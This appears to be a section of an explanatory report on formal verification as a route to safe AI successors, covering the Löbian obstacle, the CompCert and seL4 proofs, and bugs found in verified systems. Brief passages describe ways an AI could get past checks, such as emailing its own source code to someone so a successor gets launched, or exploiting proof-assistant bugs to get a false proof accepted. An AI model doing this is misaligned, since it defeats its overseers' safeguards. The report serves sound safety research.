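The second requirement refers to itself, but this is harmless because a program can contain a description of its own specification. If the first program meets both requirements and the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs of true statements, then by induction every later program meets them too. The programs in the chain only have to run the checker, not prove that it is sound.

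The policy must still define what counts as starting a program. A successor could produce another system without using any instruction that launches programs, by emailing source code to someone who then runs it.

Chlipala describes a chain that needs even less checking. A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that its output always behaves like the program it was given. If such a compiler is written in the language it compiles, it can compile itself, and the same proof covers the result and, by induction, any number of further rounds. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, already compiles itself this way.

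If the compiler is deterministic, this kind of self-improvement stops after one round, because both versions compute the same function and so the second round produces the same machine code as the first. To get further, somebody has to write new source code, which needs its own proof, or the compiler has to search for better programs and use its gains in speed to search more widely. Chlipala proposes the second approach as a research problem.

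### The Gödel machine

In these chains the checker stays the same. Schmidhuber's earlier design allowed a system to replace even that. The system in Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that measures success. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

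utility of switching to it now > utility of carrying on as before.

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new program, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, each switch is the best available in a particular sense. The alternative, carrying on as before, includes continuing to search, so the machine switches only if it has proved that waiting for a better rewrite would be worse.

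Some rewrites have easy proofs. If the machine is rewarded for pressing a lever, and its initial program begins with a long set-up phase, the machine can prove that it should skip the rest of the set-up and press the lever forever. The proof requires no knowledge of how its later self will reason.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system of this kind, if it includes basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But the restriction is particularly awkward when the improvement is to replace the system with a successor that will itself act on proofs.

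### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, meaning agents that pass their important properties on to their successors. Their agent takes an action b only if it has proved, in some formal theory T, that

b → G,

where G is the statement that its goal is achieved. The goal could be that nothing violates a safety policy. The agent now considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

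It cannot predict what the successor will do, or it would hardly need the successor. It knows only that whenever the successor takes an action b, T proves b → G. To approve the successor, it must get from "T proves b → G" to "b → G" for actions it hasn't examined. If □φ means "T proves φ", the agent needs T to prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ of this form. This looks harmless, since it only expresses the agent's confidence in its own reasoning. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ.

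The proof uses a sentence ψ that T proves to be equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. T can also confirm that it has proved ψ, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
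4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" only if T is inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The agent can't give blanket approval to its successor's proofs. It can still approve a particular action by first proving b → G for it, but then it has to do the successor's reasoning in advance.

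A stronger theory can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₁ be T with every statement □φ → φ added as an axiom. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T. An agent that begins with ten such layers can pass approval down ten times, but each generation has to reason with a weaker theory than the one before, whereas self-improvement would normally lead to stronger reasoning.

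The same problem arises if a successor tries to replace the checker with one that uses a stronger logic. Its predecessor would have to prove that the stronger logic is sound, which is at least as hard as proving that its own logic is sound.

### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to keep the logic fixed and make people, not the AI systems, responsible for trusting it. The chain with two requirements works this way, because each program proves only that its successor will consult the checker. The obstacle returns if a program must prove that the eventual outcome will be good, because it then has to infer that what the checker accepts is true.

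A fixed logic still allows a designer to use new methods of proof. Appel's system uses higher-order logic with a few axioms of arithmetic, which is enough to build up most of modern mathematics. If a designer invents a new type system or a new kind of safety argument, it can define the concepts and prove the necessary lemmas inside that logic, without changing the recipient's checker.

Designers can also replace the checker's code without changing its logic. To install a faster checker, a system has to prove that the new program accepts a proof only if the old one would accept some proof of the same statement. This is an ordinary claim about two programs, like the claim that a faster sorting function still sorts. Proving it doesn't require proving that the logic is sound, and anyone who trusted the old checker has the same reason to trust the new one.

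Another approach does not require certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. These results concern idealised agents, and a high expected utility is a weaker guarantee than a proof that a program never breaks a rule.

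The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for an AI system that must justify its own standards of proof, or those of an equally powerful successor, from within its own logic. It matters much less for the proposal to build successors as explicit programs, as long as people choose a strong enough logic at the start and no successor can change it. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker, meets this condition. Such a rule can't reduce the amount of proof that a large program needs, and the packet filters, which have no loops and a simple policy, give little idea of how much that might be.

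## What did it take to verify a compiler and an operating-system kernel?

Two projects from the 2000s give a better idea of how much work larger proofs take. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs separate from each other. Both are practical programs with thousands of lines of code, and people proved their functional correctness in proof assistants before AI systems could help.

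### What CompCert's theorem says

A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler is correct, so Xavier Leroy and others at INRIA, a French research institute, built a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Leroy described it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* in 2009. The compiler produces assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor that was popular in aircraft.

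Let S be a source program and C the compiled program, and write S ⇓ B if running S produces the behaviour B. A behaviour records every input and output, and whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong if it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem covers every S, C and B:

if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B, and B is not "going wrong", then C ⇓ B.

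The theorem applies whatever S is for, so one proof about the compiler is useful for every program it compiles. If someone has proved that the behaviour of S meets a specification, the compiled program meets it too.

The theorem needs the condition about going wrong because compilers remove useless work. If a program divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs normally even though the source program goes wrong. Leroy also points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, much like the sorting function that always returns an empty list. Only testing shows that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

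### One step of the compiler proof

CompCert compiles in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, most of which differ only slightly from their neighbours. Leroy gave each language a precise meaning and proved separately that each pass preserves behaviour. Passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run in sequence, so these proofs combine into a theorem for the whole compiler.

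One pass decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers. Suppose the program contains the instruction

r7 := r3 + r5,

and never reads r3 again. The compiler can then store r3 and r7 in the same register, A. If it stores r5 in register B, the instruction becomes

A := A + B.

If r3 is 2 and r5 is 3, then A is 2 and B is 3 before the instruction, so the registers match the variables. Afterwards r7 and A are both 5. But r3 is still 2 in the original program, so its register no longer matches it. This does no harm, because the program never reads r3 again. Leroy therefore says that the two programs are in corresponding states if they have reached the same point, have the same memory contents, and satisfy

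value of r = value stored in the place assigned to r

for every variable r that the program may still read.

For each kind of instruction, the proof shows that if the two programs' states correspond before a step, then both programs perform the same input and output during the step and their states still correspond afterward. The initial states correspond, so by induction the programs behave identically for the whole run. Computer scientists call this method *simulation*. The correspondence is an invariant, like the one in the sorting proof, but it relates the states of two programs.

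If the program did read r3 later, sharing register A would be a mistake. Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is hard, and CompCert's method for doing it is difficult to prove correct. So Leroy left the method unverified, and wrote and verified a small checker for its results. The checker stops the compilation if two variables that the program needs at the same time share a register. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way.

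The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. In Leroy's tests on a small set of programs, the compiled code ran more than twice as fast as code from GCC, a standard compiler, with GCC's optimisations turned off. It was 7% slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation and 12% slower at the second.

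### Three descriptions of one kernel

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only what cannot run outside the kernel, and device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. When Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues announced the proof (2009, *seL4*), the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to the developers' group, Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C but not the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel.

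The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides which program thread runs next, shows how they differ:

- The *abstract specification* allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
- The *executable model* searches queues of threads in order of priority, and takes turns among threads of equal priority.
- The C code implements the queues with arrays and pointers.

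A lower level *refines* a higher one if it behaves only in ways that the higher one allows. The main theorem is

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(executable model) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification).

Klein and colleagues proved each part by simulation, but in the opposite direction from Leroy. CompCert's languages are deterministic, so Leroy could start from a step of the source program and find the matching step of the compiled one. seL4's abstract specification often allows several outcomes, so its proof starts from a step of the more detailed description and finds a permitted step of the more abstract one.

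The theorem covers malicious programs too, because the model lets user programs make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access. It implies that the kernel never crashes, that every request to it finishes, and that no malformed request can subvert it, if the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the unverified code hold.

The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort of relating the executable model to the abstract specification. One invariant requires that, in a list where each item points to the next and previous items, going forward one item and then back returns to the same item. Any function that writes through a pointer could break such a list, so the proof has to cover the whole kernel, not just the functions that manage lists.

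Some invariants exist only because the kernel has to be fast. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching all of memory for references would be slow, so it checks a single pointer in a tree that records who has permission to use what. To prove that this check is enough, the team needed several more invariants connecting the tree to every object in the kernel.

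### How the team made the kernel provable

The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes a function's effects on shared data explicit. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, where it became the executable model. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, which took only about two person-months.

They also restricted the C they used. They banned pointers to local variables, so that a write to memory could never change a local variable. They avoided `goto` and function calls through pointers, because both make it harder to know what code runs next.

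Concurrency was a bigger problem. If other code can run between any two instructions, a proof has to cover what that code might do at every point. The verified kernel runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) switched off most of the time. At a few chosen points it checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it abandons the current operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again.

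Most kernel operations check that a request is valid and permitted before changing anything, so a failed check leaves nothing to undo. Applications supply the memory that the kernel uses on their behalf, so the team had to prove that the kernel allocates memory correctly, but not that the allocations are sensible.

These choices had little effect on ordinary speed. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles in an optimised version the team had not yet verified, compared with 206 in a related kernel with handwritten assembly code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reported that by 2014 the verified version took 227 cycles and the best unverified version 188. The choices had a greater effect on the kernel's guaranteed response time to interrupts, which the team thought was about ten times as long as it needed to be. Shortening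 it would have required more interruption points, whose invariants took a lot of work to prove.

### What the proof cost

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design, write and test. The proof took another 20.5, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into proofs about the kernel itself. The proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of C. The team estimated that a similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof, because the tools now existed. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, put the cost of the original project at about five times that of good conventional engineering.

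Before verification, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code. Verification found 144 more. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the executable model, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

CompCert took much less work to verify than the kernel, although the two are of roughly similar size. This is probably partly because a compiler divides naturally into passes that each depend only on the language they read and the language they write, whereas most functions in a microkernel share the same data. Leroy also wrote his compiler in Coq's own programming language, so he didn't need a mathematical model of C to reason about the compiler's own code.

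### Proving that the specification is secure

Functional correctness doesn't show that the abstract specification is a good one, so the seL4 team also proved further properties of the specification. One is *integrity*, meaning that no program can change data without permission. That proof took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

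*Confidentiality* means that no program can read or infer data without permission. Proving it took 40.7 person-months, partly because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. The problem is the same as in Chlipala's example of the email server that may list messages in any order. If a specification lets the scheduler pick any thread, a scheduler that picks according to another program's secrets still meets the specification. The team spent 18.5 of those person-months removing such choices from the abstract specification and repairing the existing proofs. They also changed the scheduler, because its decisions could leak information.

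The original proof stopped at the C code, so it relied on GCC to compile it correctly. CompCert can compile seL4, but its theorem covers only programs that obey the rules of C, and kernel programmers break some of those rules on purpose, for instance by treating a number as a memory address. The team instead built a tool that compares each compiled function with its C version and uses automatic solvers to prove that they match. This took about two person-years. The tool worked for all the C functions in the original proof at GCC's first level of optimisation, and by 2014 for 79% of functions at the second.

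### Which versions have proofs in 2026

Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs. In May 2026, seL4's *Verified Configurations* listed the full set, from confidentiality down to the compiled binary, for only one configuration, on a 32-bit Arm processor. The 64-bit RISC-V version had proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The 64-bit Arm and x86 versions had proofs of functional correctness, and an integrity proof for 64-bit Arm was in progress.

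No multicore version of the seL4 kernel has been verified, 17 years after the first proof. Heiser writes that the team is working on a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core and so avoids much of the difficulty of several cores sharing data. Heiser also expects a proof in 2027 for the version that controls how much processor time each program gets, a feature that matters in cars and aircraft.

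### How much proof breaks when the code changes

The seL4 team checks the proofs automatically after each change to the code, which shows them which parts they have to repair. Klein and colleagues reported how long some of these repairs took:

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines a few existing ones | 1 day | Under a week |
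| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much work as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The change added permissions that appeared whenever a program received certain messages and disappeared after one use. Some conditions that the old proofs needed were no longer true, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

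The designer of a successor would therefore have a strong reason to prefer small, local improvements over changes to the basic design. Someone who only tests software has the same incentive, but can run the old tests on the new design immediately.

### How proof effort grows with size

Klein and colleagues looked for patterns in the seL4 data that could help predict how much effort other proofs would take. Specifications were roughly proportional in length to the code, and the effort a proof took was roughly proportional to its length. But the length of a proof grew with about the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by how many definitions the statement depends on. These results suggest that a specification twice as large needs about four times the effort.

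The evidence for the square law is limited. It fitted well only after the researchers removed definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. In a wider archive of about 200 Isabelle developments, it held for only about 50, although software proofs were among those that fitted best. The researchers measured size differently in different parts of the study, and they don't claim to have a method for predicting costs.

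If the square law does hold, dividing a program into parts saves a great deal of work. As Heiser explains, splitting a specification of size n into k equal parts reduces the effort from n² to

k · (n/k)² = n²/k.

He calls this highly optimistic, because the parts also need specifications for how they interact. It would also help little with seL4, whose functions are too interdependent to separate.

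The work needed to verify a successor could depend heavily on how proof effort grows with program size. Segerie and Gédéon imagined a program of 100 million lines, about 11,500 times as many as seL4 had in 2009. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. If effort is proportional to size, the larger program's proof would take about 130,000 person-years. If effort grows with the square of size, it would take about 1.5 billion. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast that one AI developer's models will do the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work in 2030, which would easily be enough for the lower figure but is about 800 times too small for the higher one. Both figures are rough calculations rather than predictions, since they extrapolate so far from one small kernel. But the difference between the two figures suggests that the number of lines may matter less than whether the program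 divides into parts with small specifications.

AI systems may also reduce the labour per line of proof. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model that proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026).

### A short account of correct behaviour

In a 2011 talk, *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy described compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification". CompCert's theorem fits on one line, although it relies on precise definitions of the source and target languages. The definition of CompCert's version of C takes 1,100 lines, and Leroy could base it on a published standard. The source program already determines what the compiled program should do, so nobody had to decide that.

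seL4's abstract specification has about 4,900 lines and took four person-months to write. It is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in Isabelle's notation. The team made some 300 changes to it while proving that the executable model refined it, so it was not right the first time. But they were working on a familiar kind of program, from a family of kernels that dates back to the 1990s, and could usually agree on what the kernel ought to do.

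A general AI system has no comparable specification. Its developers want it to write software, answer medical questions and give sensible advice, but nobody has written a few thousand lines of logic that determine which answers are right.

A designer can avoid writing such a specification by using an existing program as the standard. The seL4 team did this for the optimised code that passes messages, proving that it has the same effect as the slower code it replaces. A designer could similarly try to prove that a faster successor behaves exactly like its predecessor. This wouldn't work for a successor that is supposed to give better answers, because every improved answer would violate the specification.

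## What still went wrong in software that had been proved correct?

The theorems about CompCert and seL4, if true, rule out certain failures. Other researchers have checked verified software by feeding it random inputs, simulating crashes and reading the code. They found faults, nearly all in places that the proofs did not cover.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug, since they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

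The method works only if each program has exactly one correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and allows a compiler to do anything when one occurs. In 52 other cases, the compiler may choose between several options. Csmith analyses each piece of code before adding it to a program, discards pieces that could allow more than one correct output, and adds checks around risky arithmetic.

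Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Most of the work went into two open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM:

| Part of the compiler | Bugs in GCC | Bugs in LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimises the program) | 49 | 75 |
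| Back end (produces machine code) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

In one typical LLVM bug, the compiler shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3". This is valid only when the first constant is less than the second. Zero is not less than −3, but LLVM compared the two as unsigned numbers, and the 32 bits that represent −3 also represent 4,294,967,293. The compiled program therefore gave the wrong answer when x was 0. Any attempt to prove that this optimisation preserves behaviour would have failed at the comparison.

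CompCert also had bugs. Six made it silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the front end, which at that time nobody had verified. For example, CompCert compiled

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

to code that returned 0 (false). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the answer should always be 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the offset −44,432, although the instruction has only 16 bits for it and can't go below −32,768. The description had left out this limit. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

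Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle end after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which may account for part of the difference, but Csmith also found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared with optimisation turned off. A more serious limitation is that Csmith didn't generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or strings, so the test doesn't show how CompCert handles them.

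### The unproved parts of CompCert

After Csmith's results, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused trouble. Other parts remained unproved. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines them one by one, in the official version and two modified versions.

Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. One of these allowed a user to prove a false statement by defining a type with more than 255 constructors (basic forms that a value can take). Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that got a bad optimisation past both the checker and the tests. But an AI system trying to get a false proof accepted could search for such bugs.

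Most of the bugs they describe were close to the two ends of the compiler, where the proof stops. At the source end, CompCert sometimes misread which of two variables with the same name a program meant, and reserved three bytes instead of four. At the output end, unproved code expands a few complex operations into real instructions and prints the result as text. One of the modified versions printed "nand" as "and", and nobody noticed for a while because compilers rarely need "nand". The code for copying a block of memory contained a mistake about when two registers are the same, so CompCert silently produced wrong programs on four families of processor.

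The formal description of the assembly language also had errors that did no harm at the time. For several operations, it omitted some of the registers that the operation overwrites, but CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. Many compilers skip saving the return address in functions that call no other function. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that adding this optimisation to CompCert for two of the processors would have made it produce broken programs, even though every proof would still have been accepted. A chain of successors would be exposed to the same problem, because each new design may depend on a false assumption that did not matter in earlier ones.

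Developers can remove such risks by extending the proof. The French company Framatome uses CompCert for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers draw these systems as diagrams, and the code generated from the diagrams copies many small blocks of memory. CompCert's copying code was slow, but optimising it directly would have been risky because it was unproved. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a new, fully proved pass that expands the copies into better instructions, which also shrinks the trusted base.

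### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can keep running when one fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and wrote a tool that loses, repeats and reorders network messages and makes disk operations fail. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

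They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the *shim layer*, mostly unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols, although they searched for protocol bugs specifically and the whole effort took more than eight months. In one year, users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked in the parts of the systems they covered.

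One of the shim-layer bugs made Verdi lose data. A Verdi server records each operation in a log on its disk. After every 1,000 operations it saves a snapshot of its entire state and empties the log. To recover from a crash, it loads the snapshot and replays the log. Suppose that a server has handled 2,000 operations. The snapshot on disk covers the first 1,000 and the log covers the rest. The server then saves a new snapshot as follows:

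1. It erases the contents of the old snapshot.
2. It writes the new snapshot.
3. It empties the log.

If the server crashes between steps 1 and 2, only the log is left, and the first 1,000 operations are lost. The developers had treated saving a snapshot as a single step that a crash could not interrupt. The fix is to delete the old snapshot only after the new one is safely on disk.

Many of the other shim-layer bugs also came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's protocol needs a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can do both. One crash occurred inside verified code. Verdi has a function that lists the operations another server has missed. It calls itself once for each operation, and it ran out of memory when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof showed that the list would be correct but did not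 cover how much memory the function needed.

IronFleet's specification had a less obvious gap, which was that it did not require the server to recognise repeated requests. If a client sends "add 1 to the counter" and the reply is lost, the client sends the request again, and the server should not add 1 twice. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, the program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug. They said that they knew about the omission and that the application could handle repeated requests itself. Someone who built an application without knowing this could still get wrong results from a verified server. Similar gaps have been found elsewhere. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool called IronSpec uncovered ten specification bugs in six verified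 systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass.

The other specification bug was a plain mistake. In an example program for Chapar, a user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was there, but it checked for the post instead. It reached that check only if the post was there, so the check could never fail.

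The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build tool accept every program, including one that asserted "false". The tool read the verifier's report up to the line reporting no errors and stopped before the next line, which recorded that the prover had crashed. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. Neither fault was in the part of the software that reasons about proofs.

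### What seL4's proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues were open about the assumptions behind the original seL4 proof. Besides the compiler, the assembly code and the start-up code, which it did not cover, the proof relied on three conditions:

- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffers correctly.
- The hardware works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
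- No untrusted device can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's protections.

Even if all of these hold, one program can learn another's secrets by measuring time. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how this works with two programs, T and S, that have separate memory and aren't allowed to communicate. The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that both programs share. S fills the cache with its own data. When T runs, it can send a 1 by reading a lot of its own memory, which pushes S's data out of the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. S then measures how long it takes to read its data again, and if the reads are slow, T sent a 1.

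seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't rule this out. The model behind it describes the contents of registers and memory, but not the contents of caches or how long an instruction takes. In the model, S reads the same values whether T sends a 0 or a 1, so there is no difference for the theorem to forbid. The kernel's developers did not overlook a line in the processor's manual. The agreed interface between hardware and software specifies what each instruction does and deliberately leaves its speed open, so that manufacturers can make processors faster.

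To close the leak, the kernel needs what Sison's group calls *time protection*. For every hidden part of the processor that can affect timing, the kernel must be able to divide it between the programs or reset it before switching between them. The kernel can divide the large outer caches by giving T and S memory addresses that use different parts of the cache. It can't divide the small caches inside each processor core, so it has to empty them. How long the switch takes may depend on what T did, so the kernel must also wait until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest case, before it lets S run.

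Common processors do not fully support this. Tests on x86 and two Arm platforms found no instruction for resetting many of the hidden parts, and some of those could not be switched off either, so software could not close every leak. The kernel can try to push old data out of a cache by loading other data, but Sison found it infeasible to prove that this works without knowing exactly how the cache chooses what to discard. A research processor developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features, including one instruction that resets everything in the core and waits until a set time. As of July 2026, the proof that seL4 enforces time protection was unfinished, even for the abstract specification.

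### What application developers need from seL4

Sison also claims that seL4 has "not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". These users are programs that run on the kernel, such as the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4. Researchers have verified the Microkit's main loop, which handles incoming messages, but they had to assume that each request to the kernel has the effect that seL4's manual describes in English. Nobody had proved that seL4's abstract specification guarantees those effects.

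The difficulty is greatest for requests that have to wait. Suppose program A asks for the next signal and none has arrived. The kernel suspends A and runs other programs, which may make any number of unrelated requests. When program B sends a signal, the kernel wakes A. A made only one request, but the seL4 proofs treat each entry into the kernel separately. Someone still has to prove that A's request and B's signal together have the promised effect, and that nothing in between disturbs anything A relies on. Sison knows of no earlier kernel project that proved this for requests that wait on another program. The group had nearly finished the proofs for a few important cases.

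The theorem about seL4 is still true despite this gap. The abstract specification describes what happens inside the kernel, which was the right level for proving properties of the C code. An application developer needs to know what a single program can rely on, and establishing that turned out to require new proofs.

### Which faults would grow with the program

These faults fall into four categories. The numbers in the table come from regrouping the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, with the memory shortage in Verdi counted as a missing property.

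| Kind of fault | Examples | Of the 16 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The check in Chapar's photo program | 1 |
| Missing property | Repeated requests in IronFleet, timing in seL4 | 2 |
| False assumption about hardware or environment | PowerPC offsets in CompCert, interrupted snapshots in Verdi | 10 |
| Error in tools | IronFleet's build tool, bugs in Rocq | 3 |

A successor would be much larger than any of these programs. Errors in tools should matter less as programs grow, because a proof checker stays the same size however large the program is, and each new proof gives the checker's developers another chance to notice a bug. But the software around the checker does grow. Fonseca and colleagues observe that verification has become so slow that developers spread it over many machines and store intermediate results, which creates more places for a mistake like the one in IronFleet's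 build tool. Running a small checker over the finished proof avoids most of this risk.

The number of false assumptions about the environment depends less on a program's length than on how many things it interacts with. A program could grow a thousandfold and still use the same disk and network. Developers can also extend the proof to cover more components, as they did with CompCert. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and none of the 11 shim-layer bugs. But a general AI system would interact with far more of the world than a compiler does, including people, and engineers can't look up how people will react to advice as they can look up how a disk behaves after a crash.

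A large program has many internal specifications, and the proof would expose most errors in them. If the specification of insertion sort's insertion step didn't require the result to be in order, the proof of the whole function would fail. In the same way, the Microkit proof exposed the gap in what people had proved about seL4. The outermost specification is the only one that no other proof depends on, so its errors could go unnoticed. For a compiler it is one line long, but for a system with many different tasks it would be much longer, with more room for mistakes.

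Missing properties are likely to be the largest problem, because verification doesn't fail when the specification omits a property. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for these omissions by disabling random pieces of a program and checking whether the program still passes verification. On three functions in IronFleet, it rediscovered the problem with repeated requests after an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts. The tool can find a missing property only if the program already implements it. It could not have revealed the timing leak in seL4, because the kernel had no protection against timing leaks to disable. Researchers learned about those leaks by attacking real processors.

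## Have AI agents removed the cost of proof?

People wrote the CompCert and seL4 proofs by hand, and seL4's took about 20 person-years. In 2026 AI systems took over most of this work. At the start of the year they could prove about half of a sample of seL4 theorems that people had already proved. By the autumn they had written the proof of an entire operating-system kernel that nobody had verified before.

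### From half of the theorems to all of them

An Isabelle proof is usually a list of commands that each change the *proof state*, the list of goals that remain to be proved. Zhang and colleagues used a model called AutoReal to prove 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. It was trained on about 200,000 such commands, each paired with an explanation of its effect on the proof state. AutoReal writes a whole proof at once, without feedback from Isabelle after each command.

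*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a small trained model the current proof state, has it generate 128 possible next commands, and runs them in Isabelle. The system discards any new state that repeats an earlier one or has a counterexample, and continues from the states the model ranks as most promising. For one theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model generated 8,445 commands, and these two filters removed about three quarters of the results. If the search fails, the system runs Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automatic prover, on the best states to try to finish the proof.

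This system proved 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. Many of the theorems have very short proofs, though. The success rate fell to about 20% for theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for only 36% of the benchmark's lines of proof. General-purpose models seemed even less promising. He and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem whose human proof has three steps. Both models misused seL4's special proof commands or cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help.

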